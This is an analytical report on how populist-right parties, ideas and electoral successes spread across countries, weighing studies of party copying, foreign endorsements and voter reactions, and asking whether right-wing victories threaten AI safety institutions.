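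Case histories make copying more plausible for the populist right. In the early 1970s France's National Front borrowed its ideas and logo from the neo-fascist Italian Social Movement, which was unpopular with voters. The National Front broke through in 1984 with a different message, which based hostility to immigrants on culture instead of biological race and attacked the political establishment. The Danish People's Party later reused this message almost word for word. The AfD, Brothers of Italy and Vox, all founded in 2012 or 2013, adopted similar messages.

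New parties tend to appear after other new parties in their family, whether or not those parties win votes. They also tend to follow electoral success, but only that of parties in the family that have existed for some time. This suggests that founders respond first to a related party's existence and only later to its results. For the populist radical right, electoral success abroad predicted new parties best between 2013 and 2016.

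Copying of this kind probably contributed to the long-run rise of the populist right. Danieli and colleagues found that voters' priorities and opinions couldn't explain part of that rise, and they traced most of that part to the arrival of new parties. But copying is unlikely to explain synchronized swings, because the delay averages about five years and many new parties need several more elections to break through, if they ever do. Most Western European countries also have a populist-right party by now, so few remain where a foreign success could inspire the first one.

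### When populist ideas travel

Existing parties can also adopt populist ideas. *Xs we share* (Wiesehomeier, Düpont and Ruth‐Lovell, 2024) studies the conditions under which populism spreads from one party to another, using pairs of parties from a set of 923 in 67 countries between 1970 and 2018.

They found that it spreads more easily between countries with similar levels of political and economic exclusion. A claim that the elite has shut ordinary people out is easier to adapt if the same groups feel shut out at home. Similar levels of income inequality or public corruption also help, but only after what they call a cultural prescreening. A party seems to look for lessons mainly in countries it regards as culturally close, and only then considers whether their problems resemble those at home. According to CRC, the German research center on social policy where Düpont works, this part of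 the study uses the idea of "cultural spheres".

Copying is hard to separate from common causes here, because similar countries are also the most likely to respond to the same shock with the same rhetoric. Either way, populist ideas would appear together more often in similar countries. Britain, Canada and Australia would then share more of this risk with one another than with Japan or Kenya, although all five belong to the international network of AI safety institutions.

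### Do parties follow foreign governments?

Böhmelt and colleagues argue that party strategists copy because they can't work out the best program on their own. Polls show which issues matter to voters but not how voters would react to a new policy. A party that has just won office abroad gives strategists a convenient example to follow. Tony Blair's New Labour, for instance, took tougher positions on crime and welfare after Bill Clinton won as a "New Democrat".

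They estimate that if all foreign governing parties moved one point to the right, a party at home would move 0.08 points to the right in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Each foreign party has a tiny effect, but there were 22 of them on average. The long-run shift would be noticeable, at about a third of the standard deviation of party positions. However, it assumes every government in Europe moves a full point in the same direction, which hardly ever happens.

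Parties responded no more strongly to foreign governments of their own ideological bloc than to others. If that is right, a conservative government abroad pulls social democrats to the right about as much as it pulls other conservatives.

Populist governments seem to have the opposite effect. Adams, Böhmelt and colleagues (2022), in *Backlash policy diffusion to populists in power*, applied the same method to 264 parties in 26 European democracies between 1977 and 2017. The coefficient was +0.003 for non-populists in office abroad and −0.013 for populists. If all those populists moved one point to the right, other parties would move about 0.03 points to the left in the short run and 0.10 to 0.15 in the long run.

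Adams and colleagues think this happens because populists make poor models once they govern. Populists have promised to fight the establishment, but they can't get anything done without coalition partners, civil servants and experts, and cooperating with these groups makes them look like traitors to their cause. Parties elsewhere see these problems and avoid copying the populists. Adams and colleagues don't test this explanation directly.

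When Adams and colleagues looked at populist and non-populist parties separately, they found that populist parties copied foreign populists in office and only non-populist parties moved away from them. Most parties in the data are not populist, so the average across all parties mostly reflects the non-populist ones.

The 16 governing populist parties in the study are also a mixed group, including Hungary's Fidesz and Austria's Freedom Party as well as the French Communist Party, Greece's Syriza and a Slovenian pensioners' party. Separate tests for left-wing and right-wing populists supported the main conclusion, according to the paper, but with so few parties it is uncertain how well the result applies to the populist right today.

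### The trouble with adding up governments

The studies of foreign governments have a more serious weakness because they sum the positions of foreign governing parties and also use year fixed effects. Suppose countries A, B and C each have one governing party, at positions 4, 6 and 7. The foreign sum is 13 for parties in A, 11 for parties in B and 10 for parties in C, which is always 17 minus the position of the country's own governing party. Year fixed effects remove whatever all parties share in a given year, including the 17. This leaves only the position of each country's own recent government, with the sign reversed.

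The basic regression therefore can't distinguish parties that follow foreign governments from parties that move away from their own country's government. If a country's parties drift to the left after a period of conservative rule, ρ will be positive even if they ignored events abroad. For populists, the negative coefficient could mean that parties moved towards populists who had governed in their own country, rather than reacting against populists abroad.

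Both studies control for the positions of domestic rivals, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a former government may have more influence than other parties. Böhmelt and colleagues also report that their result holds in models that account for how close and how large the other countries are. Those models are more convincing on this point because they allow two countries to have different foreign influences in the same year. The study of new parties largely avoids the problem because its sums differ between party families, so green parties, for example, can be spreading in a year when agrarian parties are not.

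Using a sum also makes "backlash" an odd description of some cases. When a left-wing populist party at position 3 enters a foreign government, the sum rises by 3. A coefficient of −0.013 predicts that parties elsewhere will move 0.04 points to the left, which takes most of them towards the new governing party.

So the evidence that parties copy foreign governments, or recoil from populist ones, is weaker than the standard errors suggest.

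### Party groups in the European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament sit in groups with like-minded members from other countries. Their staff and leaders meet regularly, and the groups organize seminars, host visiting party leaders and publish studies for national parties. If parties learn through personal contact, parties in the same group should copy one another most.

In *How Transnational Party Alliances Influence National Parties' Policies*, Senninger, Bischof and Ezrow tested this with the data from *Party Policy Diffusion*. They found a statistically significant but extremely small effect. On average, a party had about two foreign partners in its group that had recently governed. If both moved one point to the right, the party would move 0.003 points in the short run and 0.013 in the long run. On the original manifesto scale of −100 to +100, the long-run effect is 0.29 points.

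The long-run effect of governing parties in other groups was 0.007, with a standard error of 0.009. This effect isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is smaller than the effect within groups. When Senninger and colleagues simulated the two effects, the one within groups was larger in 894 of 1,000 simulations, which favors their hypothesis but falls short of the usual 95 percent standard.

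Copying was clearest among social democrats, especially from the mid-1990s. In *Social Democratic Party Exceptionalism and Transnational Policy Linkages*, Schleiter, Böhmelt and colleagues explain why social democrats might be unusual. They had strong international organizations from the start, and from the 1970s the shrinking of the industrial working class threatened them all. Conservatives and Christian democrats had looser ties and more varied problems. But even for social democrats, the long-run effect was only 0.025 points. Senninger and colleagues found no effect when they linked social democrats by party family instead of by parliamentary group.

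In its cross-border ties, the populist right today resembles the social democrats of the 1990s more than the conservatives of that time, because its parties talk about the same threat, immigration, and meet often. Senninger and colleagues also found copying in the Union for Europe of the Nations, a nationalist group that existed until 2009, although this estimate relies on very few governing parties. But the populist right is still divided, and its parties split among three groups after the 2024 European election. National Rally and Fidesz joined Patriots for Europe, Brothers of Italy stayed with the European Conservatives and Reformists, and the AfD helped found a third group after its former partners expelled it.

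### Why these results can all be true

These studies measure different things, which explains most of their apparent disagreement about whether politics spreads across borders.

| What changes at home | What happens abroad | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of new parties | Each of 15 countries gets one more new party of the family (van de Wardt and colleagues) | +0.27 parties |
| Left-right program | All governing parties move one point right (Böhmelt and colleagues) | +0.08 at first, +0.34 in the long run |
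| Left-right program | All governing populists move one point right (Adams and colleagues) | −0.03 at first, −0.10 to −0.15 in the long run |
| Left-right program | Governing parties in the same European group move one point right (Senninger and colleagues) | +0.003 at first, +0.013 in the long run |

Suppose a populist-right party wins an election and joins a government. Activists who admire it start a similar party in one neighboring country. In another, an existing populist party adopts its slogans, while the conservatives tone down their program to avoid comparison with the winning party. The studies are compatible with all of these reactions. But one can't simply add the effects up, because more populist parties and more moderate conservatives could push government policy in opposite directions.

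None of the outcomes in the table is a vote share. A new party may win almost no votes, and a change in program may attract voters, repel them or go unnoticed. In 2017, for example, Martin Schulz, the new leader of Germany's Social Democrats, set his party explicitly against Donald Trump, which Adams and colleagues use as an example of backlash. That September, the party won 20.5 percent of the vote, then its worst result since the Second World War.

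Preliminary analyses by Böhmelt and colleagues suggested that copying foreign governments helps parties at the polls, but they say this needs further study. Voters themselves may also react to foreign results even if no party changes its program, which is a separate question.

### Conferences, think tanks and money

The populist right also has extensive contacts outside the European Parliament. Caiani and Eren, in *The Transnationalisation of Illiberalism (and Democratic Resistance) in Europe*, distinguish between organizational networks, shared ways of framing issues, and joint events. The events include the World Congress of Families, which met in Verona in 2019, and the Conservative Political Action Conference (CPAC), an American gathering that now also takes place in Hungary. In July 2021 many far-right parties signed a joint declaration on the future of Europe.

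The Vatican developed the phrase "gender ideology" in the 1990s, and churches, pro-family associations and populist-right parties in many countries later adopted it. The campaign against "gender ideology" gives Catholic, Protestant and Orthodox groups a common cause despite their religious differences. Caiani and Eren describe an exchange in which religious conservatives gain political allies and populist parties gain respectability and potential voters. They also find networks that oppose the populist right, such as Italy's Sardines protest movement.

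There is also direct evidence of financial ties. In 2021 WikiLeaks published 17,000 internal documents from two Spanish organizations. According to Caiani and Eren, they show financial and strategic links between far-right parties and ultra-conservative religious groups. Governments can also fund such networks. In 2020 Viktor Orbán's government gave the Mathias Corvinus Collegium, a college and think tank in Budapest, assets worth more than a billion dollars, including shares in two large Hungarian companies. The college opened an office in Brussels two years later.

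Evidence that a party received foreign money doesn't show that the money won it votes. Slocum's example of deliberate help is Russian financing of the National Front. In September 2014 a Russian-owned bank lent the party about 9 million euros, but the party had already come first in that May's European election, with 25 percent of the vote. The loan may have helped in later campaigns, but it can't explain the earlier success, which may be what made the party worth lending to.

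The effect of personal help is also hard to measure. Van de Wardt and colleagues report that before Vox's breakthrough, a Polish member of the European Parliament invited its leader to speak there, which brought the party a lot of media attention. Giorgia Meloni of Brothers of Italy later traveled to Marbella to campaign for Vox in the 2022 Andalusian election. Vox won 13.5 percent of the vote, up from 11 percent four years earlier, but the conservative People's Party won an absolute majority of seats. These results don't show whether Vox would have done better or worse without her.

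### Support from Elon Musk and the US government

Since late 2024, powerful Americans have supported European populists far more openly than before. Axios' *With MAGA's help, Europe's far-right marches into the mainstream* (2025) reports that Trump officials have campaigned for the far right in Europe to gain more allies like Orbán and Meloni. Vice President JD Vance met the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, shortly before Germany's 2025 election. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later condemned Germany's domestic intelligence service for classifying the party as extremist. In December 2025, the administration's National Security Strategy welcomed the growing influence of "patriotic European parties".

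Researchers have studied Elon Musk's support for the AfD more closely than any other case of cross-border help. On December 20, 2024, Musk wrote on X, the social network he owns, that only the AfD could save Germany. He then interviewed Weidel on X and spoke by video at the party's campaign launch.

This clearly brought the party attention. DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) found that the AfD outperformed other German parties on X, mainly because of Weidel and her exchanges with Musk. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG found that jumps in her reach often coincided with his expressions of sympathy. But DFRLab found that much of the additional engagement came from English-language accounts. Most of their users probably can't vote in Germany. Coverage in traditional media may have mattered more, since it reaches German voters who don't use X. *Flood the Zone with Shit*, an analysis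 by the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI, concludes that Musk's interventions also increased that coverage.

After Musk endorsed the AfD, demand for Teslas diverged between German regions with different political leanings, and the company's overall sales fell, according to research by the economists Johannes Buggle, Sebastian Butschek and Elian Tenschert, presented in IZA@LISER Network's *The cost of taking sides* (2026). So many people disliked the endorsement enough to avoid the company's cars. But most people who refuse to buy a Tesla because of the AfD would never have voted for the party, so car sales are a poor guide to how many votes the AfD gained or lost.

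The election result shows no large effect from Musk's endorsement. *Elon Musk’s star power fails to help far-right AfD win German election* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that the AfD did no better than observers had expected before it. Polls in mid-December had mostly put the party between 18 and 20 percent, and it won 20.8 percent in February. It may have gained a point or two, but Musk is not the only possible cause. On the evening of December 20, the day he first endorsed the party, a man drove a car into the Christmas market in Magdeburg, killing six people. Two more deadly attacks, both by asylum seekers, followed before the election, and immigration dominated the campaign. Comparing polls from before and after December 20 can't separate Musk's influence from the effects of the attacks and the debate over immigration.

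Losing Musk's support doesn't seem to have ruined Reform UK's prospects either. In January 2025 he called for the party to replace Nigel Farage as its leader, but Farage stayed and the party continued to rise in the polls.

Endorsements from the US government have had equally mixed results. In May 2025 Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem endorsed Karol Nawrocki, the nationalist candidate for president of Poland, at a CPAC event there a few days before the final round. He won with 50.9 percent of the vote. If the endorsement persuaded one voter in a hundred to switch to him, it decided the election, but we can't tell from the result whether it did. Orbán, another of the allies that Axios lists, lost heavily in April 2026.

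How often endorsed candidates win is a misleading measure of whether endorsements help, because politicians prefer to endorse people who have a good chance. Some of the most visible support comes only after voting ends. When the AfD won 43.8 percent in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026, Musk congratulated the party and Trump posted a screenshot of the exit polls, as Common Dreams reported.

After that election, the AfD thanked Musk for his help, according to Mediaite's *Germany’s Far-Right AfD Thanks Elon Musk After Historic Election Win*. The party had more than doubled its vote share since 2021 and finished three seats short of a majority. But much of its rise in eastern Germany came before Musk took an interest. It won 33 percent in neighboring Thuringia in September 2024, more than three months before he endorsed it.

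## Do voters follow or reject populist victories abroad?

Support from foreign politicians seems to win the populist right few votes, but voters may also react to foreign election results without anyone's encouragement. Researchers have found such reactions in surveys, both for and against the populist right, but it is unclear how many votes either kind changes.

### Two opposite reactions

A victory abroad can make a similar party at home look more acceptable. People who dislike immigration may have kept quiet for fear of disapproval, and may speak up once they see how many others agree. A victory can also make the party look electable, which matters to people who don't want to waste their vote. Turnbull-Dugarte and Rama, in *When the US far-right sneezes, the European far-right catches a cold*, call this a bandwagon effect. They use "titanic effect" for the reverse, when a party loses abroad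 and supporters of similar parties elsewhere desert them.

But a foreign victory can also cause a backlash among voters. They may see the drawbacks of the winner's program once it takes effect, or they may feel that the winner threatens their country and rally around their own government.

Both reactions can happen at once. If a populist-right party gains two points from sympathizers who now think it can win and loses two points from protest voters who have been scared off, its share stays the same even though four percent of voters have reacted to the foreign result.

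### Comparing interviews before and after the news

Austria held its 2016 presidential runoff twice, with the same two candidates, because a court annulled the first vote. Norbert Hofer of the Freedom Party won 49.7 percent in May and 46.2 percent in December, a month after Donald Trump's victory. The drop fits Slocum's view that Trump's victory hurt Hofer, but other events in those seven months, including the Brexit referendum, could also have caused it.

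To get around this, researchers look for surveys that were already under way when news of a foreign result broke. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, set out how the method works. People interviewed before the news are the control group, and people interviewed after it are the treatment group. If only chance determined the date of each interview, the groups should be alike in everything except the news, and the estimated effect is

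effect = average answer after − average answer before

Some people in the treatment group won't have heard the news, which dilutes the effect. If support for a party is 3 points lower in that group and 80 percent of its members had heard, the drop among those who had heard is 3/0.8 = 3.75 points.

The comparison fails if something else important happens at the same time, or if the date of the interview is related to people's views. Interviewers often finish one region before they start the next, and people who work long hours are harder to reach. Suppose 20 percent of men and 10 percent of women support a populist party. If women are 50 percent of those interviewed before a foreign election and 60 percent of those interviewed after it, support falls from 15 to 14 percent without anyone changing their mind. Muñoz and colleagues also warn that people can see many election results coming and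 may adjust their views in advance.

In *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs*, Frese (2026) ran more than 45 million placebo tests on surveys from 40 countries to measure how often the method finds effects that don't exist. More than 10 percent of the tests were significant, though chance alone should produce only 5 percent. The main reasons were that different kinds of people answered at different stages of a survey and that opinion was already drifting. A single significant result from this method is therefore weaker evidence than its significance level suggests.

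Even a perfect comparison covers only the days around the event, so it can't show whether a change lasts until the next election. It also measures what people tell an interviewer, which may differ from how they vote.

### Two referendums and Spanish voters

In May 1993 Danes approved the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, after rejecting it a year earlier. This was a victory for the mainstream, so a backlash against it would help Eurosceptics. *Responsive Voters* (Raskin and Sadeh, 2020) uses a survey from Spain, where a general election was due 19 days after the Danish vote. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how fast they wanted European unification to advance. The average answer was 0.6 points lower after the Danish result.

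Raskin and Sadeh argue that news of deeper integration makes Eurosceptic parties more credible when an election is near. The day after the Danish vote, Spain's United Left, which had turned against the treaty, called for renegotiating it. In the Netherlands, where the next election was almost a year away, the same news had no significant effect.

The Spanish estimate relies on only 155 interviews before the result, conducted over four days. As a check, Raskin and Sadeh split those four days in half and pretended that the referendum had taken place in between. The average answer fell by 0.48 points, with a standard error of 0.26. They find this reassuring because the drop isn't statistically significant, but it is most of the size of the 0.6-point effect they attribute to the Danish vote. Answers may have been falling anyway, or the later interviews may have reached different people. At the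 election, the United Left gained only about half a percentage point.

The Brexit referendum allowed a test with actual votes. The result came out on June 24, 2016, and Spain's main stock index fell 12 percent that day, its largest drop ever. Spain held another general election two days later. In *Electoral spillovers in an intertwined world*, Delis, Matakos and Xefteris compare Spaniards at home, who voted after the news, with Spaniards living permanently abroad, most of whom had already voted. They conclude that "anti-systemic" parties lost votes because Brexit frightened voters into preferring stability. Vox was still tiny at the time, and these parties were the left-wing alliance around Podemos and various regional nationalists, most of them also on the left.

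By Delis and colleagues' main measure, anti-systemic parties were 22 percentage points less likely to gain ground in a province among voters at home than among voters abroad, a difference of four provinces out of 18. But the same calculation for the election of December 2015, six months before Brexit, gives a difference of three. The gap in vote share between voters at home and abroad had widened by 11.6 points since 2008, but 9.0 of those points were already there in December 2015. That leaves about 2.6 points to attribute to Brexit. Delis and colleagues urge extreme caution because Spain's party system had just gone through an upheaval.

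Opinion on leaving the EU seems to depend on how people think Brexit turned out. The political scientist Stefanie Walter, cited by Turnbull-Dugarte and Rama, analyzed surveys from the 27 remaining member states and found that people's views of Britain's exit influenced whether they wanted their own country to leave. Support for leaving should therefore be higher when Brexit looks successful than when it looks damaging. Part of the link may also come from people who already want to leave, since they have a reason to see Brexit as a success.

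### Trump's victory in 2016 and his defeat in 2020

Trump's first victory surprised almost everyone, which makes it better suited to this method than most elections. Giani and Méon (2019) found that it led people outside the United States to report more racially biased views on policy. Barack Obama's first victory in 2008 had the opposite effect, and the reelections of George W. Bush and Obama had none. King's College London quotes their explanation that Trump's victory reduced the social penalty for expressing racist attitudes. If so, some people only became more willing to admit what they already thought.

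Costa-Font and Ljunge, by contrast, found that the same victory made Europeans more favorable to globalization and international mobility. Views on whether immigrants contribute to the country improved by about 10 percent of the scale's range, and they found no sign that illiberal beliefs had spread.

These findings can both be true. Giani and Méon studied the gap between people's opposition to immigrants of a different race and to immigrants of their own. At least in an early version of their analysis, the gap grew because opposition to immigrants of the same race fell, while opposition to immigrants of a different race stayed the same. Europeans would then have become more welcoming on average while distinguishing more sharply by race.

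The EU became more popular after the election too. In a survey of 27 member states, about 6,400 people answered in the days before the result and 9,900 in the days after. The second group viewed the EU more favorably, and the difference was about as large as the effect of three more years of education. Turnbull-Dugarte and Rama cite this as a case of people rallying around the EU against an outside threat. But the gain was largest among people on the right, who had been the least favorable to the EU. They may have wanted a Europe that was stronger against both America and immigration, so a more popular EU isn't necessarily bad for the populist right.

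Turnbull-Dugarte and Rama studied the reaction to Trump's 2020 defeat by measuring support for a party directly. They used a Spanish survey that included 3,202 people interviewed before the American result became clear on November 7 and 628 interviewed over the following days. Those interviewed later were 5 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for Vox, or 3 points after adjusting for differences between the groups. Among people who had voted for the right in 2019, the drop was 11 points. A populist victory abroad would presumably have the opposite effect.

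However, the size of the drop is hard to believe. Losing five points would have cut Vox's support by 71 percent within days, from about 7 percent of respondents to 2 percent. Most Spanish polls, which exclude undecided voters, still put the party at around 15 percent that winter, about the same as at the last election. The later group also contained significantly more women, who are less likely to vote for Vox. Adjusting for sex and other known characteristics can't correct for differences the survey didn't record. In the narrowest window around the result, the effect on voting intentions was no longer significant.

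### Foreign success and polarization at home

A populist victory abroad can also polarize voters, with some following it and others rejecting it. In *Anti-immigration party success abroad and voter polarization at home* (2024), Böhmelt, Ezrow and Zur argue that when an anti-immigration party does well, its sympathizers in other countries become more hostile to immigration and its opponents there become more favorable. For 27 European democracies between 2002 and 2016, they used a survey question about immigrants from poorer countries outside Europe, with four answers from "allow many" to "allow none". The standard deviation of the answers, their measure of polarization, was higher when anti-immigration parties had won more votes in other countries.

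The immediate effect is tiny. If these parties' average share abroad rises by a tenth, for example from 10 to 11 percent, the standard deviation rises by about 0.006. The study also reports long-run effects of 7 to 15. These can't be changes in the standard deviation, which can't exceed about 1.5 for answers on a four-point scale. Böhmelt, Ezrow and Zur probably multiplied the effect by the number of foreign countries, about 19, which would be a mistake because their variable is already an average across those countries.

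Averaging all other countries also has the same problem as adding up foreign governments. With year fixed effects, a high foreign average mostly means that the country's own anti-immigration parties did badly. Some of the models control for the domestic result, but this leaves little independent variation to estimate foreign influence.

Böhmelt, Ezrow and Zur also compared Austrians' views before and after Germany's election of September 24, 2017, when the AfD first entered parliament. Opinions on whether immigrants pay more into the social security system than they take out became about 5 percent more polarized. On average, Austrians became more favorable to migration, which suggests a backlash against the AfD. But Austria was in its own election campaign, with immigration as a main issue, and the researchers accept that they can't rule out the campaign's influence. When Austrians voted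 three weeks after the Germans, the Freedom Party, the AfD's closest Austrian counterpart, gained 5.5 points, so any backlash wasn't strong enough to stop it from gaining.

### Canada and Australia in 2025

In spring 2025, center-left governments in Canada and Australia won elections they had seemed likely to lose, and many commentators attributed the wins to Trump. The early 2025 figures in this table are approximate polling averages. The Australian figures show each side's share of the two-party vote, counted after votes for smaller parties pass to those voters' next choices.

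| Party | Previous election (%) | Early 2025 polls (%) | 2025 result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Liberals | 32.6 | 20 | 43.8 |
| Canada, Conservatives | 33.7 | 45 | 41.3 |
| Canada, New Democrats | 17.8 | 19 | 6.3 |
| Australia, Labor | 52.1 | 49 | 55.2 |
| Australia, Coalition | 47.9 | 51 | 44.8 |

Harvard International Review's *A Toxic Brand* describes how Canada's Conservatives lost a 25-point lead. Their polling average peaked a week before Trump's inauguration in January. Trump then imposed steep tariffs on Canadian goods and talked about annexing the country, and by March 19 the Liberals were ahead. In Australia, Labor had trailed the conservative Coalition in December, according to *What Next for the Trump Effect on Foreign Policy and Foreign Elections?*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article credits Trump with helping Labor to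 a much larger win than most pollsters had expected. The Straits Times adds that the conservative leaders in both countries, who had experimented with Trump's style and ideas, lost their own seats in parliament.

Trump's victory alone doesn't seem to have hurt Canada's Conservatives, whose lead peaked about ten weeks after it. The American government's treatment of Canada changed afterwards, but so did Canadian politics. Justin Trudeau, the unpopular prime minister, had announced his resignation on January 6. Mark Carney replaced him in March and promptly scrapped the consumer carbon tax, a main target of the Conservative campaign.

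Canada's Conservatives finished only about four points below their January polls. Most of the change was among their opponents, with the Liberals gaining about 24 points and the left-wing New Democrats losing 13. Compared with the 2021 election, the Conservatives and the small People's Party together gained more than three points. A researcher measuring swings between elections would therefore record a move to the right, even though people cite this election more often than any other as a rejection of Trump.

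The shift in Australia was smaller. Labor rose by about four points between the early and final polls, and the other two or so points of its recovery were polling error. An interest rate cut in February may have helped the government, and so may the Coalition's unpopular plan to make public servants return to the office, which it dropped during the campaign. Experts disagree about how much Trump contributed in either country, according to an article that includes analysis by political scientist David Smith.

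For *Can Donald Trump Shape the Outcome of Elections Abroad?* (2026), published in *Social Science Quarterly*, Bordeleau and colleagues surveyed 1,008 people in Canada and Australia after the elections. In both countries, how important people considered Trump as an issue was related to how they voted, and the relationship was stronger in Canada. That makes sense, because Trump threatened to annex Canada but not Australia, and Canada sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, compared with about 5 percent for Australia.

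This relationship doesn't show that Trump changed anyone's vote. Suppose that 60 of 100 voters always vote for the left and 40 always vote for the right, and that Trump matters a lot to 36 of the left-wing voters and 12 of the right-wing ones. The left then wins 75 percent of the voters to whom Trump matters a lot (36 of 48), but only 46 percent of the rest (24 of 52). Trump's importance to voters is strongly related to how they vote, although nobody would have voted differently without him.

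The survey's timing adds to the difficulty. People who chose the Liberals because of Carney could have given Trump as their reason after hearing for weeks that the election was about him. Surveying the same people in December 2024 and again in April 2025 could show whether those who became worried about Trump were the ones who changed parties.

Even if Trump did decide both elections, voters may have been rallying around their governments rather than rejecting right-wing populism. Both countries had center-left governments, so the two explanations predict the same result. Their predictions would differ in a country with a populist-right government under similar American pressure, where a rally would help the government and a rejection of populism would hurt it.

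### Poland and other exceptions

Poland did not follow Canada and Australia in turning against the populist right after Trump's return. On June 1, 2025, Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing populist Law and Justice party, narrowly won the presidency with the Trump administration's endorsement. His opponent, Warsaw's center-left mayor Rafał Trzaskowski, had been slightly ahead in the polls.

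Harvard International Review gives mainly domestic reasons for Nawrocki's win in Poland. Many Poles were frustrated with Donald Tusk's centrist government, which had failed to pass its most important reforms because the outgoing president, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked them. The party's record of opposing Vladimir Putin may also have protected Nawrocki. Two weeks earlier, the Trump supporter George Simion lost Romania's presidential runoff by seven points to a pro-European candidate, after a campaign dominated by the issues of Russia and Ukraine.

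Poles didn't clearly follow Trump either. In 2020 the Law and Justice candidate beat the same opponent with 51.0 percent, so the party's share barely changed. Trump could have lowered Nawrocki's share by two points while anger at Tusk's government raised it by the same amount. The Polish result rules out a backlash strong enough to decide every election, but not a smaller one.

Poland was not the only exception. Germany's AfD, Portugal's Chega and Norway's Progress Party all gained votes in 2025 after Trump took office. In Japan's upper house election that July, the populist-right party Sanseito, whose slogan was "Japanese First", unexpectedly won 14 seats, up from one in 2022, even though Japan was also facing American tariffs. Before the election, the Council on Foreign Relations had suggested that a party that stood up to Trump might benefit.

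### When each reaction seems likelier

The table lists six conditions that could explain why voters react differently. Researchers have tested three, and the other three are conjectures that fit particular cases.

| Condition | Likelier reaction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voters already sympathize with a similar party at home | Following | Tested after Trump's 2020 defeat, with a doubtful estimate |
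| The foreign result causes immediate economic alarm | Rejection | Tested after Brexit, for mostly left-wing parties, with weak results |
| A national election is close | A stronger reaction of either kind | Tested after the 1993 Danish referendum, with a small control group |
| The foreign winner threatens the voters' own country | Rejection | Conjecture, from the timing of Canada's polls |
| Opponents of the populist right can unite behind one party | Rejection that decides who governs | Conjecture, from the New Democrats' collapse in Canada |
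| Voters are angry at their own centrist or left-wing government | No visible rejection | Conjecture, from Poland |

All three tests found their effects in Spain, and none measured how a populist-right victory abroad changed votes for the populist right at home. The conjectures have a different weakness because people formed them after seeing the results. Japan is already a problem for the idea that foreign threats lead to rejection, unless rejection takes a stronger threat than tariffs, such as talk of annexation.

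If direct threats do matter most, a hostile government in Washington would make a hostile government in Ottawa less likely, so the two countries' AI safety institutions would be less likely to come under threat at the same time. Countries that the United States does not threaten would get much less of this protection, because their voters would have little reason to rally against Washington.

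## Do right-wing victories lead to deregulation and weaker AI safety institutions?

A swing to the right endangers an AI safety institution only if it changes who governs and the new government then changes policy. In Sweden in 2026, the swing in votes did not match the change in who governed, and studies of rich democracies suggest that changes of government have less reliably led to changes in policy since the 1990s. Policies can also change in many countries at once without any swing in votes, as when deregulation spread in the 1980s, and that may be the greater danger for these institutions.

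### How the losing side kept power in Sweden

In Sweden's September 13, 2026 election, the four opposition parties won 176 of the 349 seats in parliament, three more than the parties supporting Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson, according to Xinhua's *Swedish PM unveils new gov't, outlines policy agenda* (2026). Kristersson, who leads the center-right Moderates, resigned and stayed on as caretaker, but parliament approved him for another term on November 30.

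The opposition parties, the Social Democrats, the Left Party, the Greens and the Center Party, couldn't agree on a government. The Center Party fitted in least well. In ABC News' *Sweden’s parliament hands Kristersson a new term* (2026), the political scientist Johannes Lindvall describes it as right-leaning on the economy but left-leaning on migration, social issues and the environment. Parliament rejected both the Social Democratic leader, Magdalena Andersson, and the Center Party's leader, Elisabeth Thand Ringqvist, as prime minister. The Center Party was unwilling to meet the Left Party's demands, and it then joined Kristersson after the populist-right Sweden Democrats gave up their demand for a place in the government. In Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026), Thand Ringqvist calls the new coalition her party's "third choice".

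A Swedish prime minister doesn't need a majority in favor. A nomination fails only if at least 175 members vote against it. The parliament's own report, Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), gives the votes by party:

| Party | Yes | No | Abstained or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Moderates | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Sweden Democrats | 0 | 0 | 62 |
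| Left Party | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Center Party | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| Christian Democrats | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Liberals | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 127 | 158 | 64 |

Kristersson won even though more members voted against him than for him. He needed both the Center Party's switch and the Sweden Democrats' abstention. If all 25 Center Party members had voted no, he would have faced 176 votes against, just enough to stop him. If the 61 Sweden Democrats who abstained had voted no, he would have faced 219. The September result could have produced a Social Democratic, centrist or conservative prime minister, and bargaining decided which.

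The governing side narrowly lost the seat count in Sweden's 2026 election, but Kristersson stayed on as prime minister, so a dataset that records only the prime minister's party will show no change. Sweden fits that year's anti-incumbent pattern better than his survival suggests. The Sweden Democrats lost three points of the vote and their role as the government's regular partner. But the new four-party coalition has only 136 seats, so it may still need their votes to pass laws.

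The new partner could matter for AI policy. Thand Ringqvist became business minister and calls AI the government's most important issue alongside the climate (Cavling 2026, *Nya näringsministern*). That shows interest in AI, mainly as a source of growth, but not necessarily in safety testing.

### Do right-wing governments deregulate more?

*Partisan Politics* (Potrafke, 2016) reviews about 100 studies of how government ideology affects economic policy in rich democracies. Most of them compare a policy measure, such as privatization revenue, under left-wing and right-wing governments in around 20 countries over several decades. Until the 1990s, the state was larger and did more under left-wing governments. The differences then shrank, especially in social spending. They lasted longer in privatization and in the deregulation of markets such as energy and telecoms, where Potrafke calls the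 effects "stark". The published version (Potrafke, 2017) reaches the same conclusion.

Belke and colleagues, whose work Potrafke reviews, found that right-wing governments privatized more across 22 countries between 1990 and 2001. The difference was hardly significant among EU members, possibly because EU market rules left national governments less choice. If so, party differences over AI may also be smaller inside the EU, where members share much of their AI law.

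Potrafke stresses that none of these studies identifies a causal effect. Voters who are tired of badly run state companies may elect a right-wing government that then sells the companies, but a left-wing government facing the same voters might have sold them too. It can even be hard to say whether a government is left-wing or right-wing. One dataset gave a German coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats a 4 on a common scale from 1 (right) to 5 (left), although the chancellor was a Christian Democrat. Potrafke thought it should have been a 3. The German government that created an AI safety institution in 2026 is a coalition of the same two sides, so such a score would have helped little in predicting that decision.

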